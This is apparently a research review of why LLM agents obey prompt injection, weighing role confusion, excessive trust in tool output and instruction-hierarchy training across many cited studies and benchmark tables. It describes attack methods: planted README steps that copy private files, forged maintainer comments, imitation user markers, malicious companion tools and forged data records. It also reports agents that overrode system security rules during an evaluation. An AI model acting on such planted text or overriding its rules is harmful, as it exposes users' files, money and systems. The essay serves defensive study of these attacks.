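| PIShield | Gemma-4-26B | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe picked out successful attacks better than failed ones, while the attack detector picked out failed attacks better. This is roughly what we would expect if role confusion helps an attack and recognizing the attack helps the model resist. The result matches Ye and colleagues' only loosely, because Gupta and Tembey measured how much the planted text resembled system text and placed it inside the user's message rather than under a tool label.

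They also strengthened some failed attacks by adding a line that presented the instruction as authoritative, which could itself make the text look more like system text. Attacks with this added line account for 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The gap is wider on Qwen, so the added line probably doesn't explain it. A method that tracked how much the model attended to the planted text did better than the role probe on successful attacks against both models, scoring 0.949 and 0.887. Role confusion is therefore one of several predictors of success.

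### Whether the confusion causes the obedience

Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and got results in the same direction. He then asked whether the quantity the probe measures causes the model's behaviour or only correlates with the cause. If it only correlates, the probe could still predict the behaviour, but changing the quantity wouldn't change what the model does.

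He used 16 harmful requests accompanied by text imitating the model's reasoning. Pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction, without changing any text, shifted the probe's reading but hardly changed the model's behaviour, which seemed to count against the theory. But a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also barely changed the behaviour, so his method was too weak to test the theory either way.

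Next he replaced the activations of the imitated reasoning with those from a plainly worded version, and the attack success rate fell from 75% to 25%. Random changes of the same size lowered it just as much, so he couldn't attribute the drop to roles. Two other observations made him suspect that the probe's reading accompanies successful attacks without causing them. About 95% of the difference between the imitated and plain versions lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe stopped predicting success when he compared only texts in the same style.

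In a reply to Mogford, one of the paper's authors agreed that the probe's direction is a measurement and isn't what the model acts on. The author based the causal claim mainly on the agent trials, which varied only the template and kept the command the same. Any hidden common cause of Userness and obedience would have to respond to real labels, respond to false claims about who is speaking, and affect whether the model complies. The author thinks anything that does all three would be role perception or a part of it.

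This is a good argument, but it assumes that a template affects obedience only through the perceived role. A template could also make the command stand out from the page or look like quoted data. In addition, a user label marks text both as coming from a person and as calling for action, and Userness may mostly reflect the second. If so, the trials would show that a model obeys text it has already marked as something to act on, which is not very surprising, and the speaker's identity would matter less than the theory implies.

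Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied something close to that second property in *Readable Before Actionable*. They put the same command, such as a sum to calculate, into user messages that asked the model either to carry it out or to summarise a note containing it. The speaker stayed the same, and only the command's status as an instruction or as data differed. Probes on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, distinguished the two cases with scores above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing. They did so even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and status after training the probes.

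Reducing this signal at a late layer of the 7-billion-parameter model cut the attack success rate on a controlled test from 46% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. This is the kind of causal evidence Mogford was looking for. However, the edit was drastic. According to its formula, it moved the signal from above the normal level to 31 times as far below it. The result also only partly supports role confusion, because the signal concerned whether to act on the text, regardless of who was speaking.

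Yu and colleagues also found that edits that worked against attacks from one kind of source, such as tool output, transferred poorly to others, such as stored memory. If all these attacks relied on a single internal signal for "the user is speaking", the edits should have transferred better.

### Larger models and imitation labels

Ye and colleagues probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Outsiders can't probe closed models because they can't access the activations, but they can test how those models behave. Edelman and colleagues did this with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for testing planted instructions. They disguised planted requests as new user messages, using ordinary text that resembles the special markers. Then they compared how often each model carried out the requests when the real user made them and when they appeared in a tool result.

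| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when planted | Planted as a share of asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |

The last column is the most informative because it accounts for requests a model wouldn't carry out for anyone. Four of the six models carried out a disguised request in a tool result about as often as a real one from the user. The test favored the attacker, though, because the researchers let any text through, while real applications can filter or alter text that imitates markers. The ratio also doesn't separate the effect of the disguise from how often the models would have obeyed a planted request without it.

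The disguise imitated both the content and the structure of a user message. To see which mattered, Edelman and colleagues asked models directly whether a snippet came from a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so that the content pointed to the wrong speaker. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text and added only imitation markers. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the markers did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often.

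Style therefore matters less in some models than Ye and colleagues suggest. These tests give fairly good support to their broader claim that models rely on cues an attacker can forge. Retraining a model to resist one kind of cue did little to help it resist the other, as the memorisation account would predict.

The same study links misattribution to obedience without using the earlier probes. Edelman and colleagues asked open models who had sent each part of a tool result. The models named the wrong sender for the planted text when they had obeyed it, and otherwise answered correctly. The link is still a correlation, but it doesn't depend on what Userness means.

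Role confusion can apparently arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues point to reports of Claude writing text that reads like a user's command and later treating it as a real instruction. An agent that did this could approve its own request for permission. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Instructions that impersonate nobody

Role confusion explains much less about the README experiments. A planted backup step reads like the maintainer's documentation that a README should contain. The agent can correctly represent the text as tool output and still follow the step, because the user's request gives the README some authority. Better role perception would not help the agent determine where that authority ends. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their detector. It flags tool output that the model represents as coming from someone else, so it can't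 catch a planted instruction that doesn't imitate another role.

Some models also register an attack and still comply with it. Wen and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-4B could detect an attack from the early layers, but changing activations before layer 19 had almost no effect on compliance. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered a planted instruction and a probe detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action. It had not mistaken who was speaking in those turns, unless it attributed the risky request to its own user.

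An agent can also be misled because it correctly identifies text as tool output. Gros and Gleave's experiment with mock tool results seems to be an example of this, and so evidence against role confusion as the explanation.

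## The view that the agent believes its tools too readily

On a third view, an agent can go wrong even when it knows where a text came from and obeys only its user. This happens because it too readily believes something false that a tool returned, and then does the user's task on that basis.

Suppose a user asks her agent to pay an invoice, but an attacker has changed the account number in the document the agent reads. The agent takes the steps she wanted but sends the money to the attacker. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a way to control information flow in an agent, uses a similar case to show that an attack needs no malicious instruction.

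*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It calls the error "attribution confusion" when an agent cannot tell planted instructions from its user's, and "judgment manipulation" when data sways the agent's decision without being mistaken for a command. To rule out the second error, it requires that an agent's decision *J*(*q*, *d*), for a user's query *q* and untrusted data *d*, depend only on the content of *d* that is relevant to the task. This works for hidden flattery in a paper under review, because flattery is irrelevant to the paper's quality. It doesn't help with the invoice, because a false account number is just as relevant to the payment as the true one. The agent therefore needs some idea of how reliable the document is, or another way to check the account number.

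### Why training would encourage belief

Gros and Gleave point out that the top few search results, or the output of a Python script, are typically more reliable than the user or the model's own memory. If a model expects a sum to be 412 and the program returns 421, the model is almost certainly wrong. An agent that overrode its tools in such cases would fail many of its training tasks, so reinforcement learning should teach it to defer to its tools.

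The tool role, under which a model should take tool text into account without obeying it, also encourages the model to believe its tools too readily. A model could follow that rule perfectly and still believe every claim planted in that text.

An agent may defer to a tool even when its underlying model already knows the answer. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a financial news tool that required a company's stock ticker. The model, GPT-4o-mini, knew the tickers and could use the news tool without help. When the researchers added another tool described as looking up tickers, the agent tended to call it anyway. This may be sensible, since tickers change and a model's memory goes out of date, but it lets whoever controls the lookup tool replace a fact that the model already had right.

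### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Question-answering researchers have studied this conflict by giving a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training and seeing which answer it gives. Some of the evidence suggests that instruction tuning makes models rely less on the passage.

According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues found in 2024 that tuning a model on questions it could already answer made it rely more on memory. When its memory agrees with the passage it is given, the model can answer correctly without reading the passage. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction-tuning collections depended on text the user had supplied, and suggests that models tuned on such collections learn to give that text less weight.

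Developers who want a model to use retrieved documents train it in the opposite direction. Goyal and colleagues also found that models relied more on the passage after training on examples altered so that the passage contradicted what the model knew. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses the same method to make the model trust retrieved evidence over its own memory. This is an improvement for developers worried about invented answers, but it also trains the model to believe documents that contradict what it knows, which can include planted falsehoods.

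Training a model to believe documents more may also make it less obedient. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) tuned Vicuna-7B, a small early chat model, on tasks that depended on supplied text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Part of the drop came from shorter answers, though the scores still fell by 22% on examples where the length had hardly changed. The instructions came from users, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat planted instructions.

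How training affects a model's trust in the text it is given seems to depend on the mix of examples. These studies gave models passages for answering questions and did not examine agents that fetch their own information, so they don't settle whether current agents believe their tools too much, or whether labeling text as tool output makes any difference.

### The same attacks in a user message and a tool result

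Gros and Gleave tested the tool label, expecting it to help. If tool messages have no authority, a developer who needs a model to judge a stranger's text could isolate that text by putting it in a tool result. The developer adds a mock tool call and its result to the list of messages, and the model reads them as though it had made the call itself.

They tried this on seven models and three judging tasks. In the first task, the model decided whether an answer to a school arithmetic problem was correct. In the second, it scored a response from 1 to 10, and in the third it chose the better of two responses. Each task came in five layouts:

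1. Everything was in one user message.
2. The judging instructions moved to the system message, and the stranger's text stayed in the user message.
3. The instructions stayed in the system message, and the stranger's text moved to a mock tool result.
4. The second layout gained a warning in the system message that the text was untrusted and might try to manipulate the verdict.
5. The third layout gained the same kind of warning, both in the system message and in the tool's description.

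Three attacker models each searched for an attack six times against every combination of target model, task and layout. This gave 18 attack texts per combination, and each text had to work unchanged on every question. The success rates below are averages over the 18 texts on fresh arithmetic problems.

| Model | User message only | Instructions in system message | Tool result | System message with warning | Tool result with warning |
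|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8b | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Without the warning, every model was easier to fool when the attack was in a tool result. The models graded honest answers almost perfectly in all five layouts, so the layout did not confuse them in general.

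For GPT-5.4, the attack's success rate rose from 28% when it was in a user message to 60% when it was in a tool result. Moving the instructions to the system message raised the rate to 43% by itself. Moving the attack to a tool result added another 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 38, so the effect of this step alone is uncertain.

The warning to distrust the text makes the difference much clearer. It cut the success rate for GPT-5.4 from 43% to 2% outside the tool result, but inside the tool result the rate went from 60% to 63%, although the warning now appeared in two places. This is what one would expect if GPT-5.4 had a strong habit of believing tool results. But the warning worked well inside the tool result for two other models, lowering the rate from 91% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 53% to 15% for Gemma, so tool results don't generally make the warning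 fail.

Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons across the three tasks, each between a layout with a tool result and one without. The attacks succeeded clearly more often with the tool result in 29 comparisons and clearly less often in 1, with no clear difference in the other 30. If the tool result had no effect, about three comparisons would show a clear difference by chance, split between the two directions. The comparisons overlap because the same tool results appear in more than one of them, but this is unlikely to explain a ratio of 29 to 1.

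The effect was uneven across tasks and models, though. Of the 29 comparisons, 17 came from the arithmetic task, 5 from scoring and 7 from choosing between responses. Nine of the 29 came from Qwen3-8b, the weakest model. The scoring task may understate the effect, because the program used the first rating in each reply, so a judge that quoted the attacker's "10" before giving a low mark counted as fooled. When Gros and Gleave repeated the search using the last rating, attacks succeeded less often overall, but 11 of the 18 comparisons now clearly favoured attacks placed in the tool result.

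Reasoning may reduce the effect. Gros and Gleave turned on reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini and reran the arithmetic attacks they had already found against it. The success rate fell from 71% to 25% for attacks in the user message and from 97% to 27% for attacks in the tool result, so the gap between them almost disappeared. They did not search for new attacks against the reasoning version, and such a search might reopen the gap. The two Qwen models were already reasoning in the main experiment, and both were easier to fool through a tool result than through the user message.

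Their explanation, that models learn in training to trust tools, is still a conjecture. The success rates also combine two kinds of attack. Some texts falsely claimed that the answer had already passed a check, and only these work through the judge's belief. Others imitated someone with the power to override the judge.

Results for judges may not carry over to agents. A judge only evaluates a text, so a false belief leads directly to a wrong verdict. An agent can check a claim by calling another tool or comparing it with the rest of its task, so it has more chances to notice a problem, but it can also do more damage if it misses one.

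### Agents that act on forged data

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack closer to the invoice case. Tool output usually mixes facts from the tool with text that anyone could have written. In an email, for example, the mail service fills in the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and body. An attacker can write a body that imitates the format of the tool's output, so that part of it looks to the model like a second email from someone the user trusts.

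Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2, using modified AgentDojo tasks. They found that 2 of 935 existing attacks that planted instructions succeeded (0.2%), compared with 53 of 108 new attacks that planted data (49.1%). The agent completed 86.5% of its legitimate tasks when nobody was attacking it, so it wasn't resisting instructions by doing nothing.

This is the clearest evidence that an agent can resist planted commands and still act on planted facts. A separate monitoring program, which checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request, approved 94 of the 108 planted-data attacks, which supports the claim that the agent kept to its task. However, the instruction attacks came from a public benchmark and the data attacks were new, so some of the difference in results may be due to the model developer's familiarity with the instruction attacks.

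The researchers also attacked commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. A user asked the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in an online discussion. The agents generally refused to run a command suggested by an unknown commenter, but they ran it when the commenter's text imitated a separate comment from a maintainer. Their policy about whom to believe was reasonable, and the attacker got around it by forging the maintainer's name.

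This is a mixed case, because the agent believed something false but did so because it was mistaken about who had written it. Choi and colleagues describe the error as taking untrusted data for trusted data, which resembles role confusion inside a single tool result. In a simpler test, six models answered questions about structured data, such as who wrote the first comment. A complete forged record misled them 31–43% of the time, and a fragment that didn't form a valid record misled them 12–20% of the time. When the researchers added random characters to the genuine field names and told the models to trust only those fields, the forged records almost never worked. If the models believed everything a tool returned, neither the completeness of the forged record nor the marked field names should have changed the results.

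Some of the attacks do seem to work simply because the agent believes false information. With the random characters in place, 28.7% of the attacks on the GPT-5.2 agent still succeeded. They typically added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a transaction history, and the agent included it in the total. Choi and colleagues describe an even clearer case, an attack by Zhang and colleagues in which job applicants hide invented experience in their résumés to influence a screening model. The model correctly treats the text as part of the résumé and gives the applicant credit for it.

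### Tools that misdescribe themselves

An agent also relies on tool descriptions to decide which tools to call. A tool's author writes its description, which usually goes into the system prompt along with the developer's instructions. A false claim there has a more trusted label than anything on a web page, and as *SPA* notes, it can influence the agent's plan before any tool has returned a result.

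Li and colleagues tested 66 real tools from two popular collections. For each one, an automated system wrote a malicious companion tool, described as preparing the real tool's input or checking its output. An agent then attempted five tasks with both tools available. For 50 of the 66 tools, the agent called the companion at the intended point in at least one of the five tasks.

One success in five is a generous standard, but among the tools where the attack worked at all, the median success rate was 100% for companions described as preparing input. In one run, an agent was looking up Netflix's share price and a companion returned the ticker for Nike. The agent could probably have supplied Netflix's ticker from memory.

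The agents believed the tools' descriptions whether or not they were true. They called a tool described as checking the format of data even if it contained no code for checking anything. In another trial, an agent running on Qwen2.5 chose a search tool described as "optimized for low-latency responses" over Google Search for all 30 queries. But not every such choice reflects belief. In many cases Llama 3.1 chose the altered tool about half the time, and Li and colleagues attribute most of that to its tendency to call whichever tool came first in the list.

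These results come from models of the GPT-4o generation, and they are weaker evidence of excessive trust than they appear to be, because an agent choosing between unfamiliar tools has little information beyond their descriptions. It would be more worrying if agents continued to believe a tool after it had returned bad results.

Experience with a tool could give an agent better grounds for trusting it, but an attacker can exploit that too. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool that behaves plausibly at first and does harm only when a later call meets a hidden condition. The attack is supposed to work because the agent trusts the tool by then. Yan and colleagues built 1,970 test cases, each with three trial calls followed by a proposed final action, and had various programs decide whether to allow that action.

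Models used as judges did badly. GPT-5.4 allowed 22% of the malicious actions and blocked 80% of the normal ones, and a simpler model-based judge allowed every malicious action. In one example, a judge that had read the whole exchange approved exporting a shared document even though the tool's second and third replies contained signs of inconsistent data.

This shows that it can be hard to judge an action from a tool's history. It doesn't show that trust grows with use, because the experiment didn't compare agents that had seen different numbers of honest results. The trial calls also helped somewhat, since the judging programs could barely tell good actions from bad after one or two calls and only began to after the third. A better test would plant the same false result after zero, five and fifty honest results, and check whether the agent accepted it more often as that number rose.

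### Why a neglected label would help the attacker

The mock tool results are puzzling if role confusion is the main problem. If models barely register the tool label, as Ye and colleagues' probes suggest, moving an attack under that label should make little difference, or slightly favour the defender, since the label lowered Userness a little. Gros and Gleave instead found a large effect in the attacker's favour.

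They cite the role probes as a partial explanation. If a model doesn't reliably treat text under a tool label as less trustworthy, there is no reason for the quarantine to work. This explains why the tool result failed to protect the models, but not why it made them easier to fool.

The most promising explanation is that the two experiments used different kinds of text. Ye and colleagues measured messages that sounded like users, so the style conflicted with the tool label, and the style had more influence. But the labels must have left a trace in the activations when the text was neutral, because otherwise the probes could not have learned to recognise roles. Many of the attacks in the judging experiment sounded like the output of an automated checker. The style of such a text matches a tool label, so the model may find it more believable under that label than it would find the same words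 from a user.

The label may also change how much the model believes a text without changing who it thinks is speaking. Both papers say that roles have to convey too many things, including where a text came from and how much to trust it. A probe trained to recognise the role might not detect a change in how much the model believes the text.

The tool label may have had little to do with the effect. Moving the text into a mock tool result also moved it to the end of the context, just before the model's reply, whereas in the user message for the arithmetic task, a final request to evaluate the answer came after the attack. Position matters a good deal in other settings, so it could account for some of the effect. The new layout also added a tool call that appeared to be the model's own, which might make the model more inclined to accept the result.

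Another possible explanation is that the models differ. The two studies had no model in common, and the larger closed models, which Ye and colleagues did not probe, may notice labels more. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8b is a small open model and the tool result made it easier to fool on all three tasks.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test these possibilities on an open model such as Qwen3-8b, where they can both run the attacks and measure the activations. They would need one planted text that makes a false claim without giving an instruction, such as that the answer has already passed a check, and another that tells the judge to pass the answer without making any claim about it. They would test each text under a user label and a tool label, placing it both at the end of the context and before a final request from the user.

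| If the main cause is | A false claim moved under the tool label | An order moved under the tool label |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in tools | Succeeds more often, wherever it appears | Succeeds no more often |
| Role confusion | Changes little | Succeeds slightly less often, as Userness falls |
| Position in the context | Changes little if the position stays the same | Changes little if the position stays the same |

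The researchers should also ask the model, in separate runs, whether anyone had checked the answer. If the tool label works through belief, the model should reply yes more often when the claim is in a tool result, and its verdict should usually agree with that reply. If the verdict changes but the stated belief doesn't, the label is probably affecting something other than belief.

The same design would work for an agent. The false claim could be that a software package has a new address, and the order could be a command to download from it. Researchers would record which address the agent uses, and could vary how often the tool had been wrong earlier in the task. An agent with well-founded trust should rely less on a tool that has made mistakes, while one that believes tools out of habit would keep using the address it was given.

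## The view that training can teach which source to obey

OpenAI and some other developers treat obedience to the wrong source as a mistake that training can correct. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traces harmful answers, leaks of private information and prompt injection to the same cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. If that is right, the remedy is to show the model many conflicts between instructions and reward it for following the right one.

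This view is compatible with much of the other three views. A model could start out obeying any instruction it reads, or guessing the speaker from the style, and still learn which source to obey. But what it learns has to carry over to attacks and tools that were not in the training. It also has to help when the user wants the agent to follow a document.

### The original ranking

The idea goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), who compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. Their solution was to rank the sources, with system messages above user messages and user messages above third-party text.

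"The Instruction Hierarchy" distinguishes aligned instructions from misaligned ones so that a model doesn't ignore every lower-ranked instruction. An aligned instruction fits the goals of the instructions ranked above it. If a developer has set up a bot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should comply. A misaligned instruction either opposes the higher-ranked ones, such as telling the car bot to become a gardening helper, or is unrelated to them, such as asking it to explain a physics equation.

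To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and put the pieces at different ranks. The model learned to answer as though the whole request had come from the highest rank. For misaligned instructions, it mostly learned to answer as if it had never seen them.

Wallace and colleagues treated web pages more strictly, assuming that every instruction found while browsing or using a tool was misaligned. They trained a second model to fool the first by planting instructions in search results, and trained the first to answer as if those instructions weren't there. The assumption was a simplification, since one of their own examples of an aligned instruction is a website's invitation to click for a basketball score.

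They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of training, including instructions planted in the output of tools other than the browser. Training also worked much better than describing the ranking in the system message. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

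*IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of 3,538 examples across nine tasks, found that popular models still struggled to recognise which instructions had priority.

### How IH-Challenge works

The most developed version of this training comes from Guo, Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a dataset from OpenAI. They define the ranking (system, developer, user, tool) as a procedure for narrowing down the acceptable responses. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting from the top. Then:

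*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if any response is in both sets; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message requires all answers to be in JSON, a data format. If the user asks for a joke, an acceptable response is a joke in JSON. If the user asks for plain prose, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model ignores the user's.

The obvious way to teach a model which source to obey is to generate conflicting instructions and reward it for resolving the conflicts correctly, but Guo and colleagues identify three difficulties.

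A model can break a rule from a high-priority source because the rule is hard to follow, even when it ranks the sources correctly. Training on such failures would teach it to follow complicated instructions but little about priority. Guo and colleagues therefore use very easy rules, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN.

Conflicts between instructions can also be subtle enough that a model acting as judge gets them wrong. In one example, the system message asks for a label in lower case and a developer message asks for a capital letter. The model correctly answers in lower case, but the judge marks the attack as successful. IH-Challenge instead grades each task with a short Python program, so it leaves out tasks whose right answer is debatable.

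The last difficulty is that models learn shortcuts. A model that refuses whenever a password comes up will keep every password secret, but it will also refuse many ordinary requests. Some tasks therefore include a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as making up a dummy PIN for testing, and a refusal counts as a failure.

The training then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a task, which consists of a rule in a high-ranking message, a blank lower-ranking message and a grading program. The researchers discard tasks whose graders misjudge sample answers, and review the rest by hand.
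2. An attacker model with no safety guardrails writes a message to fill the blank. It tries the message on the current version of the model in training, sees the grader's verdict, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries.
3. The model in training answers the final message several times. The program scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely.
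4. The cycle repeats against the improved model, so the attacker has to find attacks that still work.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. They mixed some unrelated tasks into the training to preserve the model's other abilities.

### What the training changed

Average robustness, or how often the model followed the higher-ranking instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained safety rules. The second result concerns users who ask for things they shouldn't get, so it provides little evidence of how the model treats text planted in tool output.

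Some tasks in the 16 benchmarks are like those in the training data, so a model should improve on them. The table shows results from outside the training set.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Public test of system rules, with distracting messages | 88% | 95% |
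| Public test of system rules, with handwritten attacks | 82% | 89% |
| Planted instructions, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Planted instructions and other conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Guo and colleagues report twelve conflict tests from outside the training set, not counting the two with planted instructions. The average score on those twelve rose from about 89% to 95%. This gain is smaller than the headline ten points, but it still cuts failures by about half. Four of the twelve tests involve keeping a password secret, which the training also covered, so those four are somewhat familiar.

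The model did not improve at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, which casts doubt on the claim that it learned a general ranking. In the training examples that Guo and colleagues print in full, the attack always goes into a user message, so the model may have learned mainly to resist users.

The internal test of planted instructions is evidence against that explanation. If most of the training attacks were in user messages, the rise from 44% to 100% on attacks in tool output is impressive transfer. But the test was a fixed set of attacks resembling one that OpenAI had demonstrated against its own browser agent, and a model with a perfect score may still fail on other attacks. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, the score improved by only three points. People who could keep revising their attacks still beat GPT-5-Mini-R on some of the training tasks.

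The model's scores on science and maths questions hardly changed, though people liked its chat answers somewhat less. When Guo and colleagues trained a version without the tasks that penalise refusal, its robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 61% instead of 77%.

### What the model may be learning

A model can score well on such tests by recognising attacks like those in its training data, as Ye and colleagues suspect. One way to check this is to train the model on conflicts that don't resemble attacks.

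In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's goal, such as summarising a paper, from its constraints, such as using three bullet points. By their analysis, IH-Challenge never sets one goal against another. They built 9,544 examples that do, all from simple text operations. In one, the system message is an instruction to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should wrap the user's message in tags without carrying it out.

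They trained two open models, with 9 and 12 billion parameters, to prefer the right answer in each pair. They then measured conflict resistance, which is performance on a task with a conflict divided by performance on the same task without one. On four benchmarks of more realistic tasks, which included instructions planted in tool results, conflict resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for the smaller model and 19.4 for the larger. The training examples contained no tools, secrets or harmful requests, so memorised attacks can hardly explain the gain.

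The models may still have learned a simpler rule based on the order of the text rather than a ranking of sources. The system message comes before the user's message in these examples, so a model could do well by treating earlier text as the instruction and later text as material to work on. The same habit would help it ignore planted instructions, because a tool result always comes after the user's request. This would be the positional shortcut that Wang and colleagues found. Testing the trained models with the order reversed would help show whether they rely on it.

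Training directly on tool output also helps. *TRACER* (2026) trained a small model against attacks in tool results, and the attacks' success rate fell from 59.4% to 15.0%. Attacks through retrieved documents, follow-up messages and messages from other agents still succeeded 16% to 20% of the time. The similar rates suggest that the model learned something that isn't specific to tools.

A trained ranking also makes the labels more valuable to an attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained on the hierarchy gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, so correct labelling becomes a security requirement. False tool descriptions already benefit from such a label, and Edelman and colleagues' imitation markers exploit the same weakness without changing any real label.

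Messages from other agents can cause trouble even when nobody is attacking. Chen and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. According to OpenAI, some of the agents mistook messages from other agents for permission to override security rules in their system messages. Under a ranking of sources, the agents should clearly have followed the system message. OpenAI had published research on training models to follow such a ranking two years earlier, so at the very least its agents hadn't learned to do so reliably.

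### The installation under the ranking

In the installation example, a backup step planted in the README copies a private file to a stranger's server. Suppose the agent has learned the ranking perfectly.

Under the procedure in *IH-Challenge*, the user's request narrows the acceptable actions to those that install the project. The README's planted backup step narrows them further, to those that also copy the file. The agent can easily do both, so the instructions don't conflict, and the procedure requires it to copy the file. A rule against sending private files anywhere would prevent this if it came from the user or a higher-ranked source, but few users would think to state one.

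The 2024 training would lead to the opposite mistake, because a model that acts as if tool output contained no instructions would ignore the commands that install the software as well as the backup step. Wallace and colleagues recognised that a rule of never following instructions found through tools was too crude, and listed it among the things to refine.

OpenAI tries to avoid both mistakes in its written rules. In the April 2025 version of the Model Spec, it told the model to ignore instructions in tool output unless a higher-level instruction explicitly delegated authority to them. "Follow the steps in the README" would count as explicit delegation, while "install this project" arguably would not. Later versions allow implicit delegation, which suits the way people use agents.

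Another part of the April 2025 rules ought to stop the backup step. Under it, an instruction is misaligned if it conflicts with the implied intent of a higher-ranked one. Someone who wants software installed presumably doesn't want her private files sent to a stranger. But the agent has to work that out from what she wants and what the step would do, because every line of the README has the same rank.

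A finer ranking would have the same limitation. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and trains the model to learn a stronger preference when the conflicting levels are further apart. This could help when a web page contradicts a system message, but it cannot give two neighbouring lines in a file different ranks.

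Even an ordinary setup step can be harmful. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes installation as a chain of delegation, in which the developer relies on the agent and the agent relies on the project's files. For the installation to be secure, each package must come from a trusted index, be the one the developer intended, and be safe to use. It reports that current agents verify none of these conditions. A command to install a package with a misspelled name is the sort of instruction the user authorised, but it may install an attacker's code.

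Sometimes the harmful step is outside the text the agent reads. In one test in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus read a README carefully and then ran the setup script it mentioned without opening it. Neither of the two models tested on this task opened the script in any run. The agent correctly judged that the README told it to run the script, but it didn't know what the script did.

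Chen and colleagues give an example that looks more hopeful. A user asked an agent to analyse a repository whose README asked the reader to run an installer. The original model tried to run it, while the trained one summarised the repository and asked before running anything. This case is easier because the user hadn't asked for an installation. If she had, the agent would have needed to run most of the commands and stop at one.

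Defenders of the training approach can reply that developers could train on the hard case directly, by planting a harmful step in thousands of READMEs and writing a program to check that the software works and that no private file has left the machine. Developers could also build on *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to make a model reason about how its instructions relate to one another before it acts on them. That work covers only system and user messages, but an agent could reason in the same way about whether installing the project requires copying a private file.

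This reply is convincing for clearly harmful steps, but less so for steps that some users would want, such as sending crash reports to the maintainers or making a backup on a company server. The right action in those cases depends on the user, so no program can grade it in advance. *IH-Challenge* leaves out ambiguous tasks for good reasons, but the README problem consists mostly of such tasks.

### False statements have no rank

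The ranking also applies only to instructions, so an agent can't use it to decide what to believe. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks whether a basketball team won last night. One search result contains a planted order to send the conversation to an attacker, and another gives the score as 121–105. The model correctly ignores the order and reports the score. Both results come from the same tool and have the same rank, so the ranking would not have stopped the model from repeating a false score if the attacker had planted one instead.

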